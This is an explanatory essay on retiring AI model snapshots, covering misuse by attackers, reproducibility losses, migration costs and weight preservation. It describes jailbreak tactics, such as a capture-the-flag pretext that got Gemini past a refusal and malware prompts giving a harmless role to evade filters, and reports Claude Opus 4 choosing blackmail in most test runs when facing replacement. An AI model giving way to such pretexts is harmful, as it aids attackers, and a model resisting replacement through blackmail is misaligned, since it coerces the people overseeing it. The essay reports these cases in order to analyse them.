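Downloadable models are a bigger problem for the argument. The malware PROMPTSTEAL used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has public weights, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. The experimental ransomware PromptLock runs OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b locally, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Earlier retirement of old snapshots by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not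 have affected either program.

Retirement can disrupt malware that depends on a hosted model. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal, a program that used GPT-4 to write ransomware, contained the address of an OpenAI service that the company deprecated in November 2023. Once such an address stops working, the program can't generate code until someone updates it. A determined author would do so quickly, but abandoned copies would stay broken.

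Providers can disable malware more precisely by revoking API keys than by retiring a snapshot. Security Affairs notes that malware with built-in keys stops working if the provider revokes them. Revocation takes effect immediately and cuts off only one account, rather than every customer using the snapshot, but the provider has to detect the misuse first.

### Which model an attacker would choose

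A simple model shows when retiring a snapshot makes a difference. Suppose an attacker can use several models. For each one, let p be the probability that a jailbreak attempt succeeds, and let u be the usefulness of a successful answer, from 0 to 100. The attacker picks the model with the highest value of

v = p × u

Removing a model lowers the attacker's result only if that model was the attacker's best option. The result then falls by the difference in value between that model and the second-best one.

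The numbers in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Model | Success probability (p) | Usefulness (u) | Value to the attacker (p × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old snapshot | 0.40 | 50 | 20 |
| Its replacement | 0.05 | 100 | 5 |
| Strong open-weight model | 0.95 | 40 | 38 |

First suppose no open-weight model can do the task. The attacker chooses the old snapshot, which has a value of 20. If the provider retires it, the attacker has to use the replacement, which has a value of 5. Retirement reduces the attacker's expected result by 75%, even though the replacement is twice as capable.

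If the strong open-weight model is also an option, the attacker chooses it, with a value of 38, whether or not the old snapshot is available. It is less useful than the old snapshot, but it rarely refuses, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Retiring the old snapshot then does nothing against this attacker, and customers still have to migrate.

In this example, the old snapshot is a better choice than its replacement if it is more than one-eighth as useful (0.05 / 0.40). To beat the open-weight model, it has to be almost 2.4 times as useful (0.95 / 0.40). The case for early retirement therefore depends at least as much on the quality of open-weight models as on the gap between the provider's own snapshots. The case weakens as open-weight models improve, unless the old snapshots still offered improve just as quickly.

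The attacker's patience matters too. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 14 attempts, this is more than 99.9% for the old snapshot but only 51% for the replacement. Multiplying by usefulness gives about 50 for the old snapshot and 51 for the replacement, so the replacement is now slightly better. An attacker willing to try 14 times and with no open-weight alternative would choose the replacement, so retiring the old snapshot would no longer help.

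Attempts aren't independent in practice, because a filter that blocks one version of a request will often block the next, and the provider may close the account after several failures. An attacker would therefore probably need more than 14 attempts before the new model became the better choice. Still, an old snapshot is most attractive to people who give up easily, and a well-resourced group has more reason to work on the newest model.

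A snapshot's usefulness to an attacker also depends on the task. Nearly every model can write a good enough phishing email, so an attacker's best choice is whichever refuses least. For a difficult cyberattack, an old snapshot may be nearly useless. A provider could therefore have good reason to retire a snapshot early to prevent one kind of misuse, even if retirement would do nothing to reduce most other kinds.

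### Evidence from real attacks

Google's threat reports of November 2025 and May 2026 describe many attackers who misused Gemini, and several who built a language model into their malware, but they describe no case in which an attacker chose an older snapshot because its safeguards were weaker.

The closest example is PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones. According to the May 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, it sends a description of the phone's screen to gemini-2.5-flash-lite and uses the model's reply to choose where to tap. Its prompt gives the model a harmless role to get past the safety filters. Google had already released Gemini 3 models by the time of the report, so PROMPTSPY was using an older generation, but the report doesn't give the reason for this choice. Flash-Lite models are small and cheap, which would suit a program that needs a quick answer for every tap.

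The experimental malware PROMPTFLUX is some evidence against this argument. It uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it, and its author chose the model name "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that the "-latest" tag gives the malware the most current stable release and makes it more resilient to deprecation. Someone who wanted a particular weakness in an old snapshot would have pinned that snapshot, since an alias can move to a better protected one. The author seems to have cared more about keeping the program running, as an ordinary developer would.

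MalTerminal used GPT-4, and the deprecated address suggests that its author wrote it before November 2023, when GPT-4 was still OpenAI's leading model. It is therefore probably not an example of malware using an old model. The Hacker News also reports that there is no evidence anyone used MalTerminal in an attack.

Much of the misuse in these reports didn't require a jailbreak. PROMPTSTEAL asked for commands to collect information about a computer and copy its documents into a folder, a request an IT department might also make. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes this point about HONESTCUE, malware that asks Gemini for pieces of code and runs them. Its prompt isn't malicious in itself, and a model without the context would be unlikely to treat it as malicious. A model with weaker refusals gives an attacker no advantage when the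 request looks innocent.

Other attackers got past refusals with simple excuses. In one case in the November 2025 report, Gemini refused to help a China-linked attacker find flaws in a system the attacker had already broken into. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which security specialists practise hacking, and Gemini provided useful information. The attacker later used the same excuse for phishing and other tasks, and so did not need to look for an older model.

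By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers wanted large-scale, anonymous access to premium models. One China-linked group tried to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. This suggests that these attackers valued capability, or at least high usage limits, and were willing to work for it. Their behavior fits the calculation for patient attackers better than the idea that they look for the weakest old model.

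An underground service called Xanthorox may fit the argument better. It claimed to run its own models, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on jailbroken commercial APIs and open-source software. A business that sells jailbroken access has a strong incentive to find the hosted model that gives the best answers with the fewest refusals, which for some tasks could be an old snapshot. It can also spread the cost of the search over all its customers.

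The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence against the argument. In its reports, Google usually writes that an attacker used "Gemini" without naming a version, so a preference for older versions could easily go unnoticed. Google also knows much more about misuse of its own models than about misuse of GPT or Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic could test the argument on their own models by comparing how often they detect misuse of each snapshot, adjusted for how much customers use it.

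### Withdrawals on safety or legal grounds

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how quickly a provider can act when it has to. Seven hours after Anthropic received the government's order, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported that access had ended. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

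The order applied to the company's newest models, which had been on sale for three days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the US government's use of export controls on AI. Older models stayed available, although Anthropic wrote in its statement on the order that tests had shown Fable's safeguards to be "substantially more effective" than those of any model it had previously deployed.

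The government was reportedly concerned that hostile actors could get past the safeguards on a very capable model. In terms of the attacker's choice, such a model has a low p and a very high u. Retiring old snapshots early addresses models with a high p and a low u.

Restoring access took much longer than ending it. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on June 26, two weeks after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included over 100 organisations, federal agencies among them. Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1.

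Anthropic complied because the order was legally binding. Bove, citing the news site Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to recall a commercial model, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic also says every safeguard in use is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so applying the standard consistently would remove the old snapshots too.

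After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone can find it

A jailbreak of an old snapshot would often score low on the first criterion, because newer or downloadable models can do the same things. It could score high on the last one, because people have had a year or more to publish techniques that work. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't say that these would include retiring a model.

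Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cites a jailbreak or weak safeguards as the reason for any retirement on its current deprecation list. OpenAI gave 88 days' notice even for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, whose name suggests a sensitive use. It deprecated the model on November 5, 2026 and will shut it down on February 1, 2027. OpenAI's rules would have allowed about two weeks' notice for a preview model, and less if the company had safety concerns.

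Providers could therefore close an exposure window within hours. They keep old snapshots available for months because customers need time to move, and nothing in the published schedules suggests that either company has yet considered an old snapshot dangerous enough to withdraw it sooner.

### Protections that a fast migration can break

Moving customers quickly can also make their software less safe. A company that builds on a hosted model often adds its own protections, such as instructions about what the model mustn't discuss or a program that checks its answers. It adjusts these to one snapshot's behavior, and they may not work with a new snapshot, even one that resists jailbreaks better.

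Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's capitalisation changed between its March and June 2023 snapshots, which suggests how this could happen. A company might have used the March snapshot to check messages for threats, with software that blocked a message only when the answer was exactly "[yes]". After the move to the June snapshot, the answer would have been "[Yes]", and the software would have let every threat through. Nothing would have crashed, so the company might not have noticed for weeks.

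Testing can catch such failures, but it takes time. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both models and compare the results before they switch. To test protections, customers have to include attacks as well as normal requests, and they may need to rewrite their instructions and retest them several times. A bank or hospital may also need internal approval for the new version. If the provider allows only a few days, some customers will skip these steps to keep their service online.

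The danger is greatest for the oldest snapshots, which providers would retire first if they accepted the argument. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few customers can have built carefully tuned protections around it. A snapshot available for a year has had time to become part of many products, including some whose developers have moved on to other work.

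## What customers and researchers lose when a snapshot is retired

When a provider retires a snapshot, most customers can move to a newer model with some work. But researchers' published results describe the old model, and nobody can run new queries on it after it is retired. How much researchers lose depends on what they want to repeat.

### What "reproducible" can mean

People use the word "reproducible" for three aims. Identical output means getting the same answer, word for word, to the same request. Re-execution means rerunning a published experiment on the same model with the same inputs. Individual answers may vary, but the overall result should hold. Researchers may also want to reach the same conclusion with another model, to find out whether a result is true of language models in general.

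| Aim | While the snapshot is available | After retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Identical output | Not guaranteed, since answers can vary even at a temperature of zero | Only saved copies remain |
| Re-execution | Possible if the study recorded the snapshot, inputs and settings | Impossible through the provider's standard API |
| Same conclusion with another model | Possible, and both models can answer new questions side by side | Possible, but only by comparison with old results |

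Pinning mainly serves re-execution, and this is also what retirement destroys.

By the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, which are the usual ones in computer science, a result is reproducible if another team gets it with the original team's materials, and replicable if another team gets it with its own. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, point out that repeating a study on a commercial model often fits neither definition, partly because the provider may have changed the model.

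In *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection*, Iuliano, De Vito and Di Nucci (2026) repeated another team's study of whether GPT models can find security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and that nobody can patch after release. They tested gpt-4-0613, one of the original snapshots, five times on the same 142 flawed contracts.

In the rerun, GPT-4 found on average 90% of the flaws across nine types, compared with 88% in the original study, and 24% of its alarms were correct, compared with 23%. Results for individual types changed more, and for one type the share of flaws found fell from 70% to 50%. The rerun therefore confirmed the original conclusion that GPT-4 misses few flaws but raises many false alarms, although its output was not identical.

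Iuliano and colleagues then gave the same task to four models with public weights. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 behaved much like GPT-4, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite and RWKV-7 found only 29% and 30% of the flaws. The conclusion holds for only some models, and the reason is unclear because the four differ in size and training as well as design.

The GPT-4 run also served as a control. Without it, a mistake in the new team's procedure could have explained DeepSeek's low score. OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0613 on October 23, 2026, and has also withdrawn the other two snapshots in the original study, so the next team can't run this check on OpenAI's standard API. Another replication, described in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), needed more than 3,000 requests to two models, and the researchers had to finish their runs on one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, before Anthropic withdrew it.

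### How much research depends on withdrawn models

Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) carried out the largest audit so far in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They had a language model list every model used in each of 74,029 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2026. The lists were 94.6% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. The team then looked up the retirement dates of closed models, whose weights aren't public, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

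Of the 20,575 papers that used such a model, 71.6% relied on at least one version that its provider had deprecated by June 24, 2026, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the provider had already shut down. A deprecated model still works until its provider shuts it down, and about half of the papers that used a deprecated model used none that had been shut down. Only 1,348 papers (6.6%) had lost every closed model they used from these providers, so other researchers could still run at least one of those models for most of the affected papers.

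These figures are probably too low now. GPT-4 appears in 6,513 of the papers, and OpenAI shut down its last GPT-4 snapshot in October. It was due to shut down GPT-3.5 Turbo, another of the most used models, on the same day.

Only 14% of the mentions of closed models named an exact snapshot. When a paper named only a family, such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues used the family's retirement date, reasoning that providers usually withdraw a whole family at once. But OpenAI shut down gpt-4-0314 seven months before gpt-4-0613. If a paper names only GPT-4, readers can't tell whether OpenAI retired the model it used in March or in October.

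Medical research has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most common models in the abstracts of biomedical papers published since 2022, counting each model once per paper. It reports that 41.6% of these mentions involved a model retiring within two years of the paper's publication.

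The paper describes this result in two ways. The results section counts mentions of models with a confirmed retirement date "within 730 days of the citing paper's publication date", which could mean before or after. The abstract explicitly includes models that had already been retired when the citing paper came out, which account for 256 mentions, or 2.9% of the total. If the abstract is right, the rest of the group, 38.7% of all mentions, involved models that were still available at publication but had less than two years left.

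This figure is out of date too. Wolfrath and colleagues listed GPT-4o, the second most mentioned model, as having no retirement date. OpenAI has since scheduled the last GPT-4o snapshots for shutdown on January 14, 2027, so every mention in a paper published in the two years before that date now belongs in the group. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a GPT-4o snapshot on Microsoft's cloud to read the abstracts, and Microsoft planned to retire that snapshot on October 1, 2026. Dong and colleagues used a model with public weights for the same job, so other researchers can still rerun it.

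Models can become unavailable within months of a study. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) measured how consistently language models describe the structure of a prompt, and finished the measurements on June 11, 2026. When Sarkar checked on August 17, ten of the 15 models named in the study were no longer available on the hosting service, including four of the eight in the main results.

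Sarkar concludes that neither the author nor a reviewer can now query the withdrawn models. This is true of the hosting service, but the models in the main results were open, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a downloaded copy. One of them, Gemma 3 12B, is the Gemma model that Iuliano and colleagues used. Sarkar couldn't verify which weights the service was running, so a downloaded copy may not match the hosted one exactly.

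### Other reasons that experiments can't be repeated

Many of these studies would be impossible to repeat even if every model were still available. Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 studies from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were fit to attempt. The researchers ran each one up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. They partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. Dong and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as a failure to reproduce any of 85 studies, because only five were tested.

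Fifty of the 85 studies had no usable code or data. Among the 18 that looked promising, missing files and unspecified software versions each affected six studies, and withdrawn models affected five. Retirement adds to a problem that researchers mostly cause themselves. Because authors can't restore a withdrawn model the way they can upload a missing file years later, retirement is harder to fix than the other obstacles.

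One of the five replication attempts also shows why exact snapshot names matter. The original study reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but Angermeir and colleagues got about 46% to 55%. The original study didn't name a snapshot, so they used gpt-4-0613 and can't tell whether a different snapshot explains the gap.

### The work of moving to a new model

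A commercial customer doesn't usually need to repeat old results. It needs the product to keep working, and the migration can even improve it. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how Verint, a business software company, replaced Claude Haiku 3 in a system that answers questions for customer service staff, in about 5.3 million chats a month. Their procedure had six steps:

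1. Choose candidates that pass internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Eleven did.
2. Drop any that can't produce the output format the product needs. Both sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss failed here.
3. Give the old and new models the same test questions and compare how often each is right and how often it declines to answer.
4. Drop any model that is clearly slower, declines much more often or can't be shown to match the old one.
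5. Check the style of the answers, and rewrite the prompt if necessary.
6. Choose models that together cover every region and type of request.

The answers were graded by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which could make mistakes, so three people marked a sample of 146 answers to measure how often it was wrong. Anthropic has since retired Claude Sonnet 4, so Verint will need a new grader as well as new models for later migrations.

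Verint chose the open-weight model Qwen3-32B for most of the work. The model's accuracy was about 6 to 10 percentage points higher than Haiku 3's, depending on the test set, and it was cheaper and faster. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models. In this case the retirement pushed the company into an upgrade it could have made earlier. But Casey and colleagues write that Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, each of which faces a forced migration roughly once a year.

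Good figures for the total cost of switching models are scarce. The search company Tursio had more trouble with its prompts than Verint did. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k but failed 2.7% of the tests on GPT-4.5 Preview and 2% on GPT-4.1. For example, the newer models misread column names and left out instructions to sort results. Tursio passed every test on GPT-4.1 after rewriting its prompts, but OpenAI will shut that model down in January 2027.

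Public code on GitHub provides evidence about smaller projects. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched it for changes that replaced a withdrawn model. The table shows the median size of a change.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents that use other software tools | 5 | 63 |
| Applications that search documents for answers | 7 | 155 |
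| Fine-tuned models | 14 | 693 |

For most of these projects, which only used prompts, migrating meant little more than changing the model name. Counting lines of code leaves out the time spent on testing, but many developers may have tested very little, since only 4.5% of the change descriptions mention an evaluation or a set of tests.

### Late migrations and missed regressions

Kim estimates that 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of these late migrations and judged that 40% were repairs to working products and that most of the rest were planned changes or tidying up. By these figures, about a third of all the migrations were repairs after a shutdown.

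Some failures were also hard to notice. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error from users, for instance by showing an apology, a blank result or, in one breed-identification app, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

Longer notice seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% of migrations came late, compared with about 14% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building chatbots. But leaving the Assistants API required customers to rewrite much of their code, which may have encouraged them to plan ahead. Migrations from GPT-4 Vision Preview came late 97% of the time despite six months' notice. Kim's data also exclude private company code and projects that never migrated. Only 8% of migrations were to another provider, so providers that give short notice seem to lose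 few customers over it.

Developers who change the model name without testing the new model can miss many tasks it does worse, even when it is better on average. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

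Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. The average maths score rose by 7.3 points, but GPT-5.5 did worse on 6% of the maths questions. If a customer's product depends on a task that GPT-5.5 does worse, the upgrade would make the product worse.

Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small formatting differences. As with GPT-4 in 2023, the newer model could still do the task but more often failed to give the answer in the exact form requested. Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models still make mistakes, so easier everyday tasks would probably show fewer changes.

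A customer can make this kind of comparison only while both models are available. Six months is plenty of time, but sixty days is tight for anyone who doesn't already have test questions and saved answers from the old model.

### Banks and medical devices

Some customers can't switch as soon as their tests pass. In 2011, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the models that banks use. They asked banks to validate a model before using it, with reviewers independent of the people who built it, and to review it again after significant changes. They expected the same for models from outside suppliers, along with contingency plans in case one became unavailable. A bank that follows this guidance has to validate the replacement before the old snapshot's retirement date, with no access to the new model's weights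 and little information about its training.

The guidance defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. A system that scores loan applicants clearly fits this definition, but one that sorts customer complaints may not, so the duty doesn't cover everything a bank does with a language model.

Makers of medical devices can face a longer delay. Most devices that need US clearance get it through a process called 510(k), which requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the language model in a diagnostic tool could easily be such a change. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time when it is waiting for the company, so the review alone could last longer than Anthropic's 60-day notice. The company also has to finish its own tests before it applies.

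Since the end of 2022, US law has also let device makers get planned changes authorised in advance. They have to describe each change and how they will test it, which is difficult if the replacement model doesn't exist yet.

These customers would be safer if they held the weights themselves or had a retirement date written into a contract. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend using open-weight models for regulatory submissions and for work that supports clinical guidelines, and archiving the weights alongside the paper.

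### How researchers can protect their work

Open-weight models are the obvious remedy for other research too, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. Dong and colleagues found that 53.6% of the computational linguistics papers published since 2023 used at least one. But most of these papers used small models, typically with about 8 billion parameters, and many universities can't afford to run the largest ones. Open-weight models also don't help researchers who are studying a closed model, such as how GPT-5 answers medical questions.

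Better reporting costs almost nothing. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist on which authors record the exact snapshot, the date they used it, their prompts and their settings. For hosted models, the checklist adds four items:

- the platform through which the authors reached the model
- whether the provider has announced a retirement date
- how others can check the results after retirement
- how much the authors used the model and what it cost

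Dong and colleagues compared this with four existing checklists, including those of two major AI conferences, and found that none asks about retirement dates or plans for after a model is retired. Readers can tell from a precise model name whether a rerun is still possible, though the name doesn't keep the model available. A precise name also prevents the kind of confusion that Angermeir and colleagues encountered with GPT-4.

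Researchers can also save every answer the model gave. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs, so could redo much of the analysis after the models were no longer available. Sarkar also reread the outputs and found that about one in five of the items models presented as copied from a prompt were not marked in it. But saved answers can't settle questions that need a new request. One DeepSeek model had returned no usable answers, perhaps because Sarkar's software stopped waiting after 60 seconds. The hosting service has withdrawn the model, so the cause remains unknown.

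A more basic objection is that a finding about one retired model may not matter much. Researchers can confirm it on newer models if it still holds, and few people need it otherwise. Some findings do carry over. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) studies whether AI-written diary entries match the records of a real person's life. The original entries dated from 2025, and when the researchers gave the same inputs to two 2026 models, both failed the check on all 60 days in the sample.

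Scientists also move on from old models quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and declines. The time it stays above half its peak is about 23% shorter for each later year of release, so a model released three years after another stays above that level for less than half as long. Release year predicted this duration better than whether the weights were public, which suggests that researchers mostly leave a model because something better has arrived. But the sample includes only models with at least three years of recorded use, so it provides little evidence about snapshots that last 14 months.

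The objection is persuasive for studies that use a model as a tool, for example to sort documents, because a newer model can often do the same job. It is weaker when the old result may be wrong, because other papers may keep citing a figure such as the 79.9% for GPT-4's translations when researchers can no longer check it against the original model.

### The loss to safety research

Safety researchers particularly need old snapshots because they often want to know whether newer models are safer than older ones. Studies score jailbreaks differently, so researchers have to run the old and new models through the same test to compare them.

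JailMeter (Huang et al.) tested jailbreaks on downloadable models and on OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. If someone publishes a new jailbreak in February 2027, researchers will be able to try it on the same downloadable models and on any newer GPT models still on sale, but not on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, at least through OpenAI's own API. If it works on the newer models, they won't know whether OpenAI introduced the weakness recently or whether the older models had it too. Saved answers from the earlier test can't help, because that test didn't include the new attack.

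Open-weight models are only a partial substitute here. They show how trained refusals have changed over time, but not how well providers' filters work.

Retirement can also remove the model a study used to grade its results. Kirgis and colleagues used gpt-5-2025-08-07 as the grader in their test of chatbots and delusions. Once OpenAI shuts it down, anyone who wants to repeat the test will need a different grader, and will first have to show that it gives similar scores. They can do this by regrading the old conversations, if the original researchers kept them.

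One reason to retire a snapshot early is that it may be easier to jailbreak than its replacement, but outsiders can test this only while both are available. If providers withdrew each snapshot within weeks of releasing a better protected one, the public would have to rely on the companies' own comparisons.

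## What happens to a model after retirement

Whether the losses from a retirement are permanent depends on what the provider does with the weights. Retirement only stops the provider's API from answering requests. It leaves four possible outcomes:

- Deletion: the provider destroys every copy of the weights, and nobody can run the model again.
- Weight preservation without access: the provider keeps the weights in storage, but nobody outside the company can use them.
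- Restricted access: some people, such as subscribers or approved researchers, can still use the model on the provider's machines.
- Open release: the provider publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

Customers can't tell whether a retired model has been deleted or stored, because their requests fail with the same error either way. They have to rely on what the provider tells them, and Anthropic appears to be the only major provider of hosted models that has made a general promise to keep retired models.

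### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it puts to significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". On a plain reading, it covers models Anthropic had already retired, such as Claude 1, although Anthropic doesn't confirm that it still has those weights.

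Anthropic calls preserving model weights a "small and low-cost first step", and the low cost is plausible. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but storing even a much larger one would cost very little compared with running it.

Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model when deprecating it. For the report, staff interview the model about its development and use, and record any preferences it expresses about future models. Anthropic keeps the transcripts and its own analysis with the weights.

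Anthropic did not promise to act on those preferences, publish the reports or let anyone use a retired model again. It wrote that keeping the weights lets it bring past models back, and that it was exploring whether to keep some models available after retirement as the cost of doing so falls. In its current deprecation list, it writes that it "hopes" to make past models public again "at some point".

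Two months later, Anthropic qualified the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of the values and character it wants its models to have. The constitution makes an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights, while the November announcement had no exceptions. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar duty in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition models because of how the company had used its customers' photos. The constitution also extends the promise a little by saying that Anthropic will "try to find a way" to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

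### The four reasons

Anthropic's first reason is that some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. Its example is Claude Opus 4. According to that model's system card, Anthropic had it play an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

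When the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, Opus 4 chose blackmail in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the new system seemed to have different values. In scenarios with more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading its case.

A model trained to expect storage instead of deletion might have less reason to resist retirement. Anthropic seems to have this in mind, because its constitution says the company will try to tell Claude that it doesn't delete weights. But the constitution cites no experiment in which this promise made a difference, although it would be easy to add a sentence about stored weights to the test emails. The Opus 4 result also gives some reason to doubt that the promise would help. If a model resists partly because its successor has different values, storage doesn't remove that motive, since the successor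 still takes its place.

Two less controversial reasons are that some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that more than 20,000 people signed petitions against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) describes users complaining that GPT-6.2 was worse.

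The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is model welfare, because a model might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic writes in its constitution that it is unsure whether Claude has any moral status but considers the question serious enough to justify caution.

The promised storage by itself addresses only shutdown behaviour and model welfare, the two of these reasons that critics dispute most. Users and researchers need to run the model, so storage doesn't help them until Anthropic restores access.

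### From Claude Sonnet 3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before the promise, Anthropic had no public procedure for people who cared about a particular model. In July 2025, a user wrote to Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, asking the company to keep Claude Sonnet 3 available for research (Clark (2025), *A letter to Kyle Fish on the Retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*). The letter apparently never reached Fish. An automated support agent replied that the retirement was standard practice and recommended the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 as a replacement. Anthropic announced the retirement of that version about three weeks after Sonnet 3 shut down.

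Anthropic piloted the new procedure on that recommended replacement, often called Sonnet 3.6, by interviewing it before its retirement in October 2025. Its answers about being retired were mostly neutral, but they included requests to standardise the interviews and give more help to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page, *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, with advice on changing models, but neither measure let anyone keep using Sonnet 3.6.

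Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and made it available on the API by request. It was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. The company wrote in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intended "to grant access liberally". It chose to keep Opus 3 available because users and researchers found the model's character unusually compelling.

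In the retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, and Anthropic suggested a blog. The company planned to post weekly essays by the model for at least three months, reviewing them first but not editing them.

Anthropic made no commitment to do the same for later models, and its record since then suggests that Opus 3 was an exception. It has retired seven more models: Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Its deprecation list doesn't mention continued access to any of them. It also omits the arrangement for Opus 3, so a researcher who read only the list would think that model was unavailable.

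Opus 4 is the most surprising omission, because Anthropic used its behaviour in tests to justify the policy. The omission doesn't break Anthropic's promise, which covers only the weights and the report, not the report's publication. Anthropic may well have interviewed all seven models, but outsiders have no reliable way to check without published reports.

### What other companies do with old weights

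OpenAI doesn't mention weights in its deprecation policy. It presumably keeps the weights of at least some models after shutdown, because it sometimes lets customers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using them, but it doesn't specify which models or for how long. Google and xAI don't appear to have promised to preserve retired models either.

xAI has, however, published some of its older models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Elon Musk described the latter as the company's best model of the previous year. For a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment on one of these models, this is more useful than a promise of storage.

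Researchers can't use OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025, to rerun a study of GPT-4, because it was a new model rather than a retired one. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports that it was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Google's downloadable Gemma models likewise don't give researchers access to a retired Gemini.

Anthropic seems unlikely to follow xAI. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that hadn't signed that summer's open-weights letter.

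### Criticism of the promise

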